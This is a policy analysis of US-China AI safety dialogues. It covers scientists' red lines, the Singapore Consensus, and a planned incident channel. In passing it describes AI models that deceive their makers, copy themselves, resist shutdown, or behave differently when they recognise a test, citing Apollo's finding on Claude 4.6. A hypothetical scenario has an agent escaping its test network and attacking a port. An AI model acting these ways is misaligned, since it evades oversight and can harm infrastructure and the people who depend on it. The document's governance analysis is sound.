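The most concrete proposals from the talks concern terrorists, criminals and other non-state actors. In *AI risks from non-state actors*, a 2026 collection of essays by two American and two Chinese participants, Kyle Chan proposes that the two countries agree on guardrails for what models will reveal about cyberattacks and chemical or biological weapons, because otherwise attackers will use whichever country's models are less strict. Chan also wants the governments to share information about people who have tried to misuse AI, and to set up emergency lines in case an attacker makes an operation look like the other country's work.

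Both Chinese authors accept the danger and say that China and the United States have a special responsibility to address it. Qi Haotian of Peking University supports guardrails that the two countries adopt in parallel, as well as small technical exchanges, but opposes broad limits on the spread of AI capabilities. Zheng Lefeng of CISS thinks that cooperation between two countries will not be enough, because attackers can move to systems elsewhere, and wants to extend it through the United Nations. The other American, Michael O'Hanlon, is more doubtful about enforcement, because computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that help inspectors monitor nuclear programmes.

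The collection consists of four separately signed essays, and the two Chinese authors attach conditions that Chan does not. Some accounts overstate the agreement among the essays. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026), for example, calls the collection a report on a "common understanding" of these risks.

Zheng explains that the subject is easier than military AI because the aim is to keep dangerous capabilities from third parties, so neither country has to limit its own AI development or disclose how its forces use AI. Sun Chenghao, in the Xiao and colleagues collection, writes that secrecy, weak trust and the difficulty of verification limit what the two governments can do about AI and nuclear weapons. The teams have faced the same constraint. When an audience member at the 2025 webinar asked how the two militaries' approaches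 to AI compared, Schneider said that the United States had published its policies and that the Americans were still waiting for public Chinese equivalents.

Even so, many leading Chinese companies release models that anyone can download and modify, so strict rules on access would restrict their business more than that of American companies that keep their models on their own servers. Qi objects to broad limits, and avoiding them would protect those releases. Sharing names could also cause trouble, because Chan counts misinformation as misuse, and Beijing might want to name a dissident whose videos it considers false.

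### Evidence that the talks influenced governments

According to the April 2024 Brookings article, Brookings and Tsinghua kept their talks discreet partly to help their governments gain the confidence to talk directly. MacCarthy and Schonander go further, writing that the talks "helped lay the groundwork" for Geneva, but they offer no evidence. An anonymous participant in the Thailand series told DefenseScoop that without unofficial talks, AI would probably not have been on the agenda when Biden and Xi met in 2023. This is plausible, since officials need to feel comfortable with a technical subject before they recommend it to their leaders, but the participant was assessing their own work.

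Events in Geneva suggest that any preparation was limited. In the 2026 podcast, Hass, who has taken part in the Brookings talks for years, called the official meeting "shambolic" and "diplomatically unprepared." The unofficial talks may have helped persuade the governments to meet, but they evidently did not produce an agenda that both delegations accepted.

The evidence that the talks had influence is somewhat stronger for the leaders' statement on nuclear weapons. The experts agreed that humans must control the final decision to use these weapons, and Brookings published their view about seven months before Biden and Xi endorsed the same principle in Lima, so the experts were not copying the leaders. But Washington had already been urging China to adopt the principle, so any influence would have been mainly on Beijing, whose reasons for agreeing are not public.

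The timing also suggests that the essays may have influenced policy on non-state actors. They appeared before the May 2026 summit, after which Treasury Secretary Bessent promised a protocol on the same subject, MacCarthy and Schonander reported. However, Anthropic's limited release of its Mythos model that spring had alarmed officials about cyberattacks, which could explain Bessent's interest without any influence from Brookings.

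The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025) published a consensus agreement from its unofficial dialogue on the digital economy, with recommendations to both governments. Researchers can compare those recommendations with later policy. Tracing the influence of the Brookings-Tsinghua talks would instead require officials' testimony or internal papers. The planned incident channel may provide a better test, because officials will have to decide which losses of control to report, and both teams have already written definitions.

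### Criticism and the participants' reply

Sceptics doubt that the Chinese participants speak for themselves. The Chinese team has included two retired senior colonels and, according to its own list, "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified". Two members of the glossary group work at the National University of Defense Technology, which belongs to the Chinese military. Their entry on autonomous weapons closely repeats the government's position.

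The Chinese members have some room to disagree with their government. Xiao wrote in September 2026 that Beijing had yet to set out a clear public agenda for the new official dialogue, leaving the United States to shape many of the proposed topics. A government spokesperson would not have made even this mild criticism. The American team is also close to its government and relied heavily on Pentagon definitions.

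Participants see such closeness as part of the point. The former official in the Thailand series assumed somebody at every meeting was collecting information on the Americans, and did not mind, because a report through Chinese intelligence would carry their message to Beijing faster. This reasoning is good for passing messages but weaker for changing minds, since a Chinese expert who agrees with an American proposal may only be repeating a position Beijing already held.

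The other complaint is that seven years of meetings have produced little beyond two glossaries and some essays. Xiao Qian accepts that political tension limited progress and new sanctions made meetings harder. But Xiao says the talks achieved their original aim of building a channel and mutual understanding, and points out that the five recognised nuclear powers needed ten years to agree on a glossary of nuclear terms. Hass likewise describes progress as "jagged", with some meetings that seem to achieve nothing and occasional jumps. The comparison with the nuclear glossary is fair on speed, but governments wrote the nuclear glossary and had to agree on its contents, while the Brookings and Tsinghua teams could leave their disagreements in separate documents.

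## The scientists' dialogues and their agreed statements

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams worked mainly on security and military AI. AI scientists have met separately since October 2023 in the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Participants from the United States, China and other countries have signed a joint statement at each of the five meetings. Many of them also worked on the Singapore Consensus, a list of priorities for safety research, or the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review that governments requested in 2023.

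In these documents, scientists from both countries emphasise loss of control more than either government does. This could mean that experts agree whatever their nationality, or that the organisers invited people who already agreed.

### Five statements and a set of red lines

Four professors convened the first dialogue: Yoshua Bengio of Montreal, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua. It took place at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. The Safe AI Forum, originally a project of the American research organisation FAR.AI, hosted the later meetings in Venice, Shanghai and London with various partners.

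The table draws on IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* for the first four meetings. The London entry comes from Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026).

| Meeting | Main concern | What the signatories wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Uncontrolled development of frontier AI | Coordinated safety research and governance |
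| Beijing, March 2024 | Catastrophic and existential risks | Red lines for AI development |
| Venice, September 2024 | Global preparation for AI emergencies | Emergency agreements, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Models that deceive their makers | Compulsory safety tests, red lines that outsiders can check, systems designed to be safe from the start |
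| London, April 2026 | Cyberattacks and biological misuse | Joint prevention by governments |

The Beijing red lines are the most specific part of these statements. The first is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself unless people explicitly approve and help. IDAIS applies this to exact copies and to new systems of similar or greater ability. The signatories also wanted no system to seek undue power or substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction. Silicon UK reported two more red lines, which cover systems that can carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on their own and systems that can mislead their creators about the chance of crossing the other lines.

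Some of these lines are much easier to test than others. A laboratory can give a model the necessary tools and see whether it can copy itself. Testing for "undue" power-seeking is harder, because the testers first have to agree which gains in power are undue, and a model may behave well only because it recognises the test.

The line on cyberattacks has not held up well. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) notes that Anthropic reported in detail how someone had misused its model for largely automated attacks in 2025. It adds that the company's later Mythos model is increasingly able to carry out attacks by itself. Developers kept building such models, and the scientists who drew the line had no power to stop them.

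Enforcement was a main subject in Venice, according to the organisers' announcement, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). The signatories proposed requiring developers to show their own country's authorities that a system would not cross the red lines. Countries could restrict market access for those that did not comply with global standards, according to the extracts in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The signatories also asked for more money for safety research, including research on how to verify developers' and states' claims about their systems.

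Futurism complained that the Venice statement was vague about the risks, which is a little unfair because the signatories referred back to the Beijing red lines. Its other complaint, that the statement left open whether the new bodies would belong to the United Nations, is more serious. A Chinese regulator could certify that a Chinese model is safe, but the US government would have no reason to believe it without some way to check. The Venice signatories acknowledged that this still needed research, so they had no working method to offer governments.

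The signatories in Shanghai argued that some AI systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' control. The London statement turned to attacks by people and warned that, within a year, non-state actors with limited skills could obtain some of the cyberattack methods that only states now have. This brought the scientists closer to both governments, which already gave high priority to misuse by criminals and terrorists.

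### Who signed the statements

Chinese companies took part earlier than American ones. The chief executive of Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, and ByteDance's head of research signed the Beijing statement, but nobody from a leading American developer did. Sam Bowman of Anthropic signed the later statements in Venice and Shanghai, where he was the only signatory from a leading American developer.

The Chinese signatories also include people closer to their government. Fu Ying, the former vice minister, signed in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. Two officials of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research body under China's industry ministry, signed in Shanghai. No serving US official appears on the first four lists. The Chinese signatories therefore have a more direct route to their government, but also more reason to avoid positions it would dislike. The statements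 are probably better evidence of which positions Beijing tolerates than of which ones Washington would accept.

### The Singapore Consensus

On 26 April 2025, the Singapore government brought together more than 100 people from 11 countries to agree on priorities for technical safety research. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, divided the research into three categories:

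- Risk assessment measures how likely and how severe a harm is, for example by testing whether a model helps people plan a biological attack better than they could without it.
- Development covers methods for specifying what a system should do, building it and checking that it does so.
- Control covers monitoring a system after its release and intervening when it goes wrong.

The scope excluded policy research, which made agreement easier. Chinese and American scientists can both want better tests for deception without having to discuss who should see the results or what governments should do about them.

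A second meeting, in May 2026, produced a new edition with a fourth category, societal resilience, which means preparing hospitals, networks and other systems for attacks and failures that developers do not prevent. Bengio and colleagues added it because misuse and malfunctions had increased. They also wrote a companion report on AI agents, with ten principles such as giving an agent no more access than it needs and making sure people can interrupt it.

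Testing had become harder in the meantime. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Anthropic's Claude 4.6 often remarked that it was being tested. Apollo concluded that its tests could not provide reliable evidence of whether the model was aligned. A regulator in either country would have the same trouble with such a model, so better tests are an obvious subject for joint work. In both editions, the contributors call subjects like this "areas of mutual interest", meaning research that rivals can share with little disadvantage to themselves. They compare this sharing to Boeing and Airbus exchanging information on aviation safety.

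The 2026 priorities also cover openly released models. Bengio and colleagues want developers to retrain such a model for harmful purposes before releasing it, to find out how dangerous it could become. This would affect Chinese companies in particular, since many of them release their best models openly. Alibaba staff are among the contributors, though this does not commit the company to running such tests.

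### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, has a more official origin, because the countries at the 2023 summit in Britain asked for it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Loss of control comes under malfunctions, alongside ordinary unreliability. The systemic risks are effects on jobs and on people's ability to make their own decisions.

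The second edition leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the first covered, to concentrate on risks from the most capable models. This makes it less useful as a common text for a dialogue on ethics. Neither its headings nor the Beijing red lines include political content, which comes first in China's binding rules for chatbots.

China and the United States took part in these projects through different kinds of institution.

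| Document | Chinese participation | American participation |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus, 2025 | Universities and state-backed laboratories, but none of the large technology companies | Universities, non-profits, and staff of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft |
| Singapore Consensus, 2026 | Also Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance, Huawei and CAICT | Much the same, with no federal agency |
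| International AI Safety Report, 2026 | A government nominee on the expert panel; Yao and Zhang as senior advisers; no company among the industry reviewers | Many academics, and several companies as reviewers, but no government nominee |

The report's expert panel includes nominees from 29 countries, among them China, Britain and India. The US government stayed off the panel, so the report's findings cannot be treated as positions Washington has accepted, although American companies commented on the draft. Chinese companies did not comment. China's nomination also commits Beijing to very little, because the panel only gives technical advice and the report does not recommend policies.

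### What the participants disagreed about

The clearest record of disagreement concerns loss of control. Song and colleagues quote the first edition of the International AI Safety Report, which found a broad consensus that AI at the time could not cause it. Experts differed widely about the next several years. Some thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because it would be so severe. The passage does not divide the experts by country, so the disagreement may be within each country's research community rather than between the two.

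The 2026 edition of the Singapore Consensus drops this passage from its section on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues still think current systems cannot cause a full loss of control, and they describe assessing the risk as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". They also think researchers can now measure some of the abilities involved, such as resisting shutdown or self-copying. None of this shows that the sceptics of 2025 changed their minds.

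Other disagreements are hard to find in the Singapore documents because of how the organisers produced them. They sent a draft to all the participants, revised it after several rounds of comments, and aimed to keep the points of broad consensus. They would probably have dropped a proposal that half the participants disliked. This method works well for finding subjects to fund, but a diplomat who wants to know where Chinese and American scientists differ would learn more from the deleted passages.

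### Where the scientists differ from their governments

Most of the Beijing red lines concern what an AI system might do against its developers' wishes. The US government's testing centre has no task devoted to that danger, and China does not yet require companies to test for it.

Even when leaders use the scientists' terms, they may mean something else. DigiChina found that Xi Jinping first mentioned AI loss of control, as far as is known, in a July 2026 speech, but thought it unclear whether he meant the risk that worries safety researchers. An essay published the day before in the Party's main theory journal had suggested a broader idea of human control, which included preserving people's own judgement and power. By that standard, people could lose control by letting chatbots think for them, even if every chatbot obeyed its operators.

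The two groups also differ over restraint. Red lines would require developers to stop before building certain systems. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026), a newsletter from an American think tank that works on technology competition, reports that neither government agreed to slow anything down when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. Trump said afterwards that he still meant to outpace China.

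The gap between governments and other groups extends beyond these two countries. Before a United Nations meeting on AI in 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, and that most other groups ranked safety first. Governments answer to people who want jobs and growth, so they would probably rank the risks differently from computer scientists even if they accepted every technical claim in the agreed statements.

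### Real agreement or selected participants

The organisers of the Singapore meeting wanted to show that researchers agreed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore Conference on AI, 2025) states that it "aims to demonstrate substantial consensus" on research. Max Tegmark, who helped to plan the meeting, told Euronews (2025) that an earlier summit in Paris had left the false impression "that people don't agree about AI safety". The philosopher Toby Ord, who signed in Beijing, told Silicon UK that he had found "remarkable agreement" there, but he could speak only for those who attended.

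Many participants attend repeatedly. Of the 32 people on the IDAIS list for Shanghai, 21 had signed at least one earlier statement. Six people signed all of the first four statements, including Adam Gleave and Fynn Heide, who run the two organisations behind the series. Six of the eight members of the committee that planned the first Singapore Consensus had already signed an IDAIS statement, as had eight of the 14 on the 2026 steering committee.

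The documents are not independent of one another, because several people worked on more than one of them. Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report, signed the IDAIS statements and helped lead both Singapore meetings. Two lead writers of the 2026 consensus, Stephen Casper and Sören Mindermann, also worked on the International AI Safety Report, from which the Singapore editions took much of their material. Saad Siddiqui, who led the comparison of 44 Chinese and American documents, works for the Safe AI Forum and signed the IDAIS statements in Venice and Shanghai. The concern about loss of control that appears in all these texts therefore mostly reflects the views of one network.

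A broader group can set different priorities. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a report for the China-based World Internet Conference, has contributors from Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei, telecommunications companies and other mostly Chinese institutions. Two of its leaders signed IDAIS statements. Zeng Yi signed three, and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge signed the one in Shanghai. Yet the report names crime and other misuse, false information and failures of critical systems as the most pressing concerns, and describes the conditions that could trigger catastrophic risks as still "insufficiently understood".

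The contributors ranked the risks by urgency, so they can place loss of control below fraud and still consider it far more severe. For harms that would be hard to reverse, they recommend tests before release, capability thresholds set in advance and a way to shut the system down. These precautions resemble the ones the IDAIS signatories want. The broader group seems to agree more on precautions than on how soon the worst danger will arrive.

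There is also evidence that concern in China extends beyond the IDAIS network. In July 2025, Zheng Nanning warned that self-improving AI systems could escape control, according to AI Safety in China's *Special Edition*. Zheng had briefed the Politburo on AI that April and is not on the IDAIS lists. The standards committee TC260 wrote similar warnings into official guidance.

The agreement among the signatories is probably sincere. Yao and Zhang are eminent enough that they could have refused to sign, and a company head gains little commercially by endorsing limits on self-improving AI. But the statements cannot show how common such views are among researchers in either country. A survey of randomly chosen researchers in both would be much better evidence.

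### What followed from the statements

The scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials the day after agreeing on them in Beijing. The organisers wrote in *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* that the officials "expressed enthusiasm". Two months later in Geneva, the Chinese delegation reportedly dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic. The officials in Beijing may have been merely polite, or may have had no say over the delegation's instructions.

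TC260's first safety framework, published six months after the Beijing meeting, describes AI that copies itself and seeks power. This closely resembles the red lines, but researchers had written about both dangers for years, so TC260 could have found them elsewhere. The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, says in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) that statements such as those from Ditchley and Beijing "informed subsequent official (Track 1) negotiations". This is plausible in general, but the American and Chinese accounts of the Geneva and Lima meetings do not mention the scientists.

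The statements' influence on other unofficial texts is easier to trace. A World Economic Forum article (2025) refers to the Beijing statement and proposes similar limits on unauthorised self-replication and help with weapons. In September 2025, Bengio, Russell, Zeng and others endorsed the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which asks for an international agreement that outsiders can verify. eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026* reports that the signatories gave governments until the end of 2026 to reach one. By early December of that year, governments had made no such agreement.

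Some research addresses the same dangers. Pan Xudong of Fudan University, who signed in Shanghai, has tested whether models can copy themselves without human help, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus, by Bengio and colleagues, cites this work. But it is a Chinese project, not a joint one. No joint US-Chinese research project, model test or technical standard appears to cite the IDAIS statements, and neither government appears to have adopted a binding rule that does. The Singapore Consensus has at least had a second edition, which involved more Chinese companies, and the World Internet Conference report cites the Consensus.

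The scientists have kept trying to reach politicians. On 30 April 2026, Xue Lan and Tegmark spoke about existential risk at a meeting on Capitol Hill chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders, according to Tsinghua University's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). Both had signed IDAIS statements and helped plan the first Singapore meeting. In an interview with Fudan University (2026) that March, Siddiqui said that enthusiasm for AI safety summits was fading, while verification had become a key issue. He suggested that AI research institutions and national laboratories in different countries work together to develop a common understanding of the risks.

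## The 2026 leaders' meetings and the AI incident channel

Official talks on AI resumed in 2026, two years after Geneva, and this time the presidents started them. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen between May and November and planned a fourth meeting in Miami. The meetings led to an AI dialogue, a decision to set up an incident channel and, by the American account, an understanding about the role of humans in military decisions. Each government described the dialogue and the channel in only three sentences, leaving officials to settle most of the details.

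| Date in 2026 | Place | What happened on AI |
|---|---|---|
| May | Beijing | The presidents agreed that their governments would hold talks |
| Weekend of 19 September | New York | The trade delegations held a first AI session |
| 23–25 September | Washington | The two sides agreed on a regular dialogue and an incident channel |
| 10 November | New York | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described both in a speech |
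| 19 November | Shenzhen | The presidents discussed AI, including its military use |
| Mid-December (planned) | Miami | Fourth meeting, at the G20 summit |

### From Beijing to New York

China announced the dialogue first. On 19 May, after Trump had returned home, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had agreed to hold government talks on AI. Guo said the talks were meant to promote the development of AI and improve its governance, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

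The White House had made no formal announcement by then, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, so the first American accounts came from television interviews. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, and that he wanted some even though they were hard to agree on "when we are competing with each other". Bessent told CNBC that the US and China would write a protocol on best practices to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. He described China as "substantially behind us" but advanced enough for the two countries to talk as AI superpowers.

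Guo, Trump and Bessent described the same agreement differently. Guo said it included help with development, which Bessent did not mention, while Trump seemed unsure whether rivals could restrain themselves at all. Specialists assessing the visit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* called the promise of the new channels uncertain.

The talks took four months to arrange. In July, Reuters reported plans for a September meeting before Xi's visit to Washington. The meeting would cover the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). Asia Times (2026) also expected intellectual property protection, a subject that includes American complaints about distillation, to be near the top of the agenda.

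According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators said the Trump administration was interested in talks because it feared that Beijing was gaining the upper hand, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a conference in Shanghai that month. Bessent had said in May that the United States was comfortably ahead. Chinese commentators and US officials were thus each telling their audiences that their own side was negotiating from strength. Such claims make talks easier to defend at home, but they are weak evidence of why either government wanted to talk.

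The first session took place in New York during the eighth round of trade consultations. On 24 September, China's commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yadong, listed the topics discussed, including tariff cuts, a trade council and an investment council. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that he devoted one sentence to AI, saying the two sides had held their "first dialogue on AI" under the trade consultation mechanism. Since officials had met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss AI, "first" can only mean the first within the trade talks or under Trump. The ministry did not say which risks the delegations had discussed or whether any AI specialists took part.

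### "Super Intelligence" and "AI"

Xi arrived in Washington on 23 September. The next day Trump wrote that "Super Intelligence (SI)" would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", as quoted in The News International's *Trump says Superintelligence will be a ‘big topic’ with Xi* (2026). He may have meant that he did not want the talks to restrict American companies, but the sentence is too vague for us to be sure.

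"Super intelligence" had been an official term for only days. Trump disliked the phrase "artificial intelligence" and had proposed replacing it in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly that month. The State Department instructed its staff on the change almost at once, according to Kartashov (2026) in *США и Китай создадут канал связи по инцидентам с ИИ* ("The US and China Will Create a Communication Channel for AI Incidents"), an article in the Russian state newspaper.

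The White House published the results of the visit late on Friday 25 September in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its version the next day, and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives it in full. The table shows both versions of the AI passage, with the American wording as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

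| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of SI | To exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
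| Channel | They agreed to establish one for "SI incidents" | They agree to establish one for "AI incidents" |

The sentences match so closely that the negotiators almost certainly worked from a common draft. Both versions mention risks and benefits, so the Americans accepted a subject that China had wanted since May. Both also refer to the "next exchange", which implies that New York counted as the first. Neither version commits the governments to anything beyond exchanging views and setting up the channel.

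Two of the differences are small. The American "by November" would allow an October meeting, which the Chinese "in November" would rule out. "Established" suggests that the dialogue already existed, while "agree on the establishment of" could mean that it still had to be set up, but this difference may come only from the translation.

The White House said that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) and *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026). Yet the Chinese government used "AI" throughout its own list. Chinese negotiators may have agreed only that the Americans could use the new name in their text, or the White House may have overstated what they accepted.

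Researchers have long used "superintelligence" to mean a system that far exceeds human abilities. The American government now uses nearly the same words for all AI, including chatbots that answer tax questions. A Chinese official who translates "SI incidents" literally could conclude that the channel covers only extraordinary systems, when the Americans meant any AI system that causes a serious problem. The ambiguity is similar to that of *anquan*, but this term is American, and one sentence in a joint text could clarify it.

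The US and Chinese presidents discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen in November without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). It is therefore unclear whether their reported shared interest in "superintelligence" concerns AI in general or machines that people might be unable to control.

Commentators disagreed about how much the visit achieved. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* that it ended "without a formal AI agreement", but published this a few hours before the White House released its text. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), a reprint from a Philippine newspaper, describes a summit with more pomp than substance. It contrasts Trump, who had repeatedly dismissed fears about AI, with Xi, who said the technology must develop under human control.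 Analysts quoted by CBS News also saw no major breakthrough, but valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating.

AI comes seventh of the eight items on China's list, after cooperation against illegal drugs and before the loan of two giant pandas to the Atlanta zoo. The order may not reflect importance, since the pandas were presumably placed last as a goodwill gesture, but AI was clearly not the centre of the visit for Beijing.

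### The Treasury and the trade delegations

Bessent has been the main American voice on the dialogue from the start. According to Berkowitz, Bessent focused on the incident channel at the New York meetings. In 2024, the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side.

There are practical reasons for the change. Bessent was already negotiating with Vice Premier He Lifeng, and their teams had held eight rounds of talks by September. The Geneva delegations had no other business to bring them back together, and they never met again. Trade officials have to meet anyway, so they can add a session on AI without waiting for a separate visit. The Treasury also has its own interest in AI because banks are obvious targets for AI-assisted cyberattacks.

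But the Treasury doesn't test models or command military forces. The Commerce Department handles model testing and chip controls. Bessent had publicly disagreed with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over those controls before playing down the dispute in November, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. Bessent can carry a message to Trump, but he needs other departments to explain how a model failed or to change which chips China can buy.

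Holding the talks within trade consultations benefits China because restrictions on chip sales, which the Americans had kept off the AI agenda, are an ordinary subject for trade negotiations. Chinese delegates can discuss model testing and object to the chip restrictions on the same day without formally linking the two. This may make Beijing more willing to take part than it was after Geneva. It also makes it easier for either side to treat safety as a concession to be exchanged for something else.

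The arrangement could make the channel fragile, because a government that suspended the trade talks over tariffs might stop the AI sessions too. An alert system is most useful when relations are bad and each side is inclined to suspect an attack. The military crisis line had already failed at such a time, during the 2023 balloon dispute. The channel would be safer from trade disputes if its staff worked independently of the trade delegations, but the governments had announced nothing about this.

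China may not regard the whole dialogue as a trade matter, even though its commerce ministry placed the New York session under the trade mechanism. The list of results from Washington has trade as item five and the AI dialogue as a separate item. A few days later, a Chinese spokesperson spoke of continuing exchanges through the "inter-governmental dialogue on AI", according to Beijing Review's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The Foreign Ministry had used this name in 2024 and again in May. China may have used the trade delegations for one meeting only, and could still send the Foreign Ministry or a different team to the next.

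### What an incident channel needs

Bessent gave the fullest public description of the channel on 10 November, at a gala of the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York. According to EconoTimes, he said that Trump had directed the dialogue and that the governments planned a way to send rapid warnings about serious incidents. In EconoTimes' later account of his remarks, either side should be able to warn the other about such incidents involving its own models.

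A channel for reporting AI incidents needs a rule for when officials should use it. The 1986 convention on early notification of nuclear accidents, which China and the United States both joined, has such a rule. It requires a country to notify others of an accident if radioactive material crosses a border, or might do so, in amounts that could matter for safety there. Some commentators have compared the AI channel to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow. Both are meant to stop a misunderstanding from becoming a conflict, but the Cold War line was for leaders to use in any crisis, so it didn't need a rule about which crises qualified.

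An AI channel would need at least five things before an official could rely on it.

| Requirement | Question for the two governments | What was public by mid-November |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Which events count as AI incidents? | Bessent mentioned incidents involving the sender's own models |
| Threshold | How bad does an incident have to be? | "Serious" |
| Decision | Who may send an alert, and with whose approval? | Not announced |
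| Staff | Who receives it, at any hour and in which language? | Not announced |
| Reply | What must the other side do, and how quickly? | Not announced |

The two governments had agreed that a channel should exist but had not settled any of the five details. Berkowitz noted in September that it was unclear what kinds of incident would justify using the line or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes reported much the same uncertainty seven weeks later.

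An incident could be defined by its cause or by its effects. A definition by cause, such as "an AI system acted against its operators' wishes", would bring in the two countries' different uses of "loss of control". A definition by effect, such as "an AI system damaged a hospital's network in the other country", would be easier to use under pressure, because the hospital's engineers can see the effects even when nobody yet knows the cause. But it would miss warnings that come before any damage, such as a report that someone had stolen a model able to help design a pathogen.

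If the governments set the threshold for alerts too low, their staff will receive so many about minor faults that they stop reading them carefully. A threshold that is too high will delay the alert until after the other side has noticed the damage and perhaps blamed somebody. The word "serious" is too vague for a duty officer to know where to draw the line. The number of organisations affected, or whether the operator had managed to stop the system, would be easier to apply.

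Someone also needs the authority to send the alert. In the United States, an AI company would probably learn of a failure of its model first. Its report might pass through CAISSI, an intelligence agency and the White House before anyone contacted Beijing. A Chinese company's report might pass through the internet regulator, the industry ministry and the Foreign Ministry. Officials at each step would have reasons to wait for more facts, and some might not want to admit a national failure to a rival at all.

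How fast the channel works depends largely on who staffs it. A message in English about a compromised server that reaches Beijing at 2 a.m. is of little use if the person on duty handles tariffs and cannot tell whether the threat is real. The two governments would need people on call who read both languages and can reach engineers quickly.

A duty to reply would also help, because a government that sends a warning and hears nothing cannot know whether the other side received it, disbelieved it or is preparing to retaliate. Even an automatic confirmation would show that the message had arrived. A promise to give a fuller answer within, say, 12 hours would help the sender judge how the other side had taken the warning, though neither side could force the other to keep that promise.

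### A hypothetical break-in

Suppose an American company tests an AI agent's hacking skills on a closed network. The agent finds a way onto the internet and breaks into the computers of a port operator in Ningbo, which it mistakes for part of the exercise. It copies some files and shuts down the system that assigns cranes to ships, though nobody at the company intended any of this.

Kartashov links the agreement on the channel to a series of similar incidents, in which American models attacked digital infrastructure in the United States and Mexico, and writes that the developers learned of them only after a considerable delay. In the Ningbo case, the port's engineers would therefore probably notice the break-in before the American company did. They would see commands from rented servers in the United States, which could equally be the work of an AI agent, a criminal or American intelligence.

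China would want to ask about it immediately. But Bessent described warnings that a government sends about its own models, and in this case that government does not yet know that anything has happened. Unless Chinese officials could also use the channel to ask questions, they would have to wait for a warning or use another line, and they might decide within hours that they were under attack.

If the company finds the break-in in its logs three days later, stops the agent and tells the US government, officials have to decide whether this was an incident. Under the American definition of loss of control from the Brookings-Tsinghua talks, the company could argue that the case does not count because it stopped the agent as soon as it checked its logs. The broader Chinese definition would cover the case. A definition based on effects would avoid the argument, since a port in another country had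 stopped working.

The alert would help the port most if it included the server addresses, the times of the commands, the files the agent touched and the weakness it used to get in. Describing the weakness could help Chinese engineers repair the system, but it might also reveal how capable the American model is, or a flaw that American intelligence agencies would prefer to keep secret. Officials would be tempted to leave the weakness out and send an alert too vague to be much help.

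Beijing would then have to decide whether to believe the message, because a government would also say "an AI did it by accident" if Chinese investigators had caught its spies. The port's engineers could check whether the company's record of commands matched their own. A match would show that the sender had access to the real logs, but it would not prove that nobody had ordered the break-in. The channel would work best if the Americans sent the message before China accused them, because an unprompted admission is more credible.

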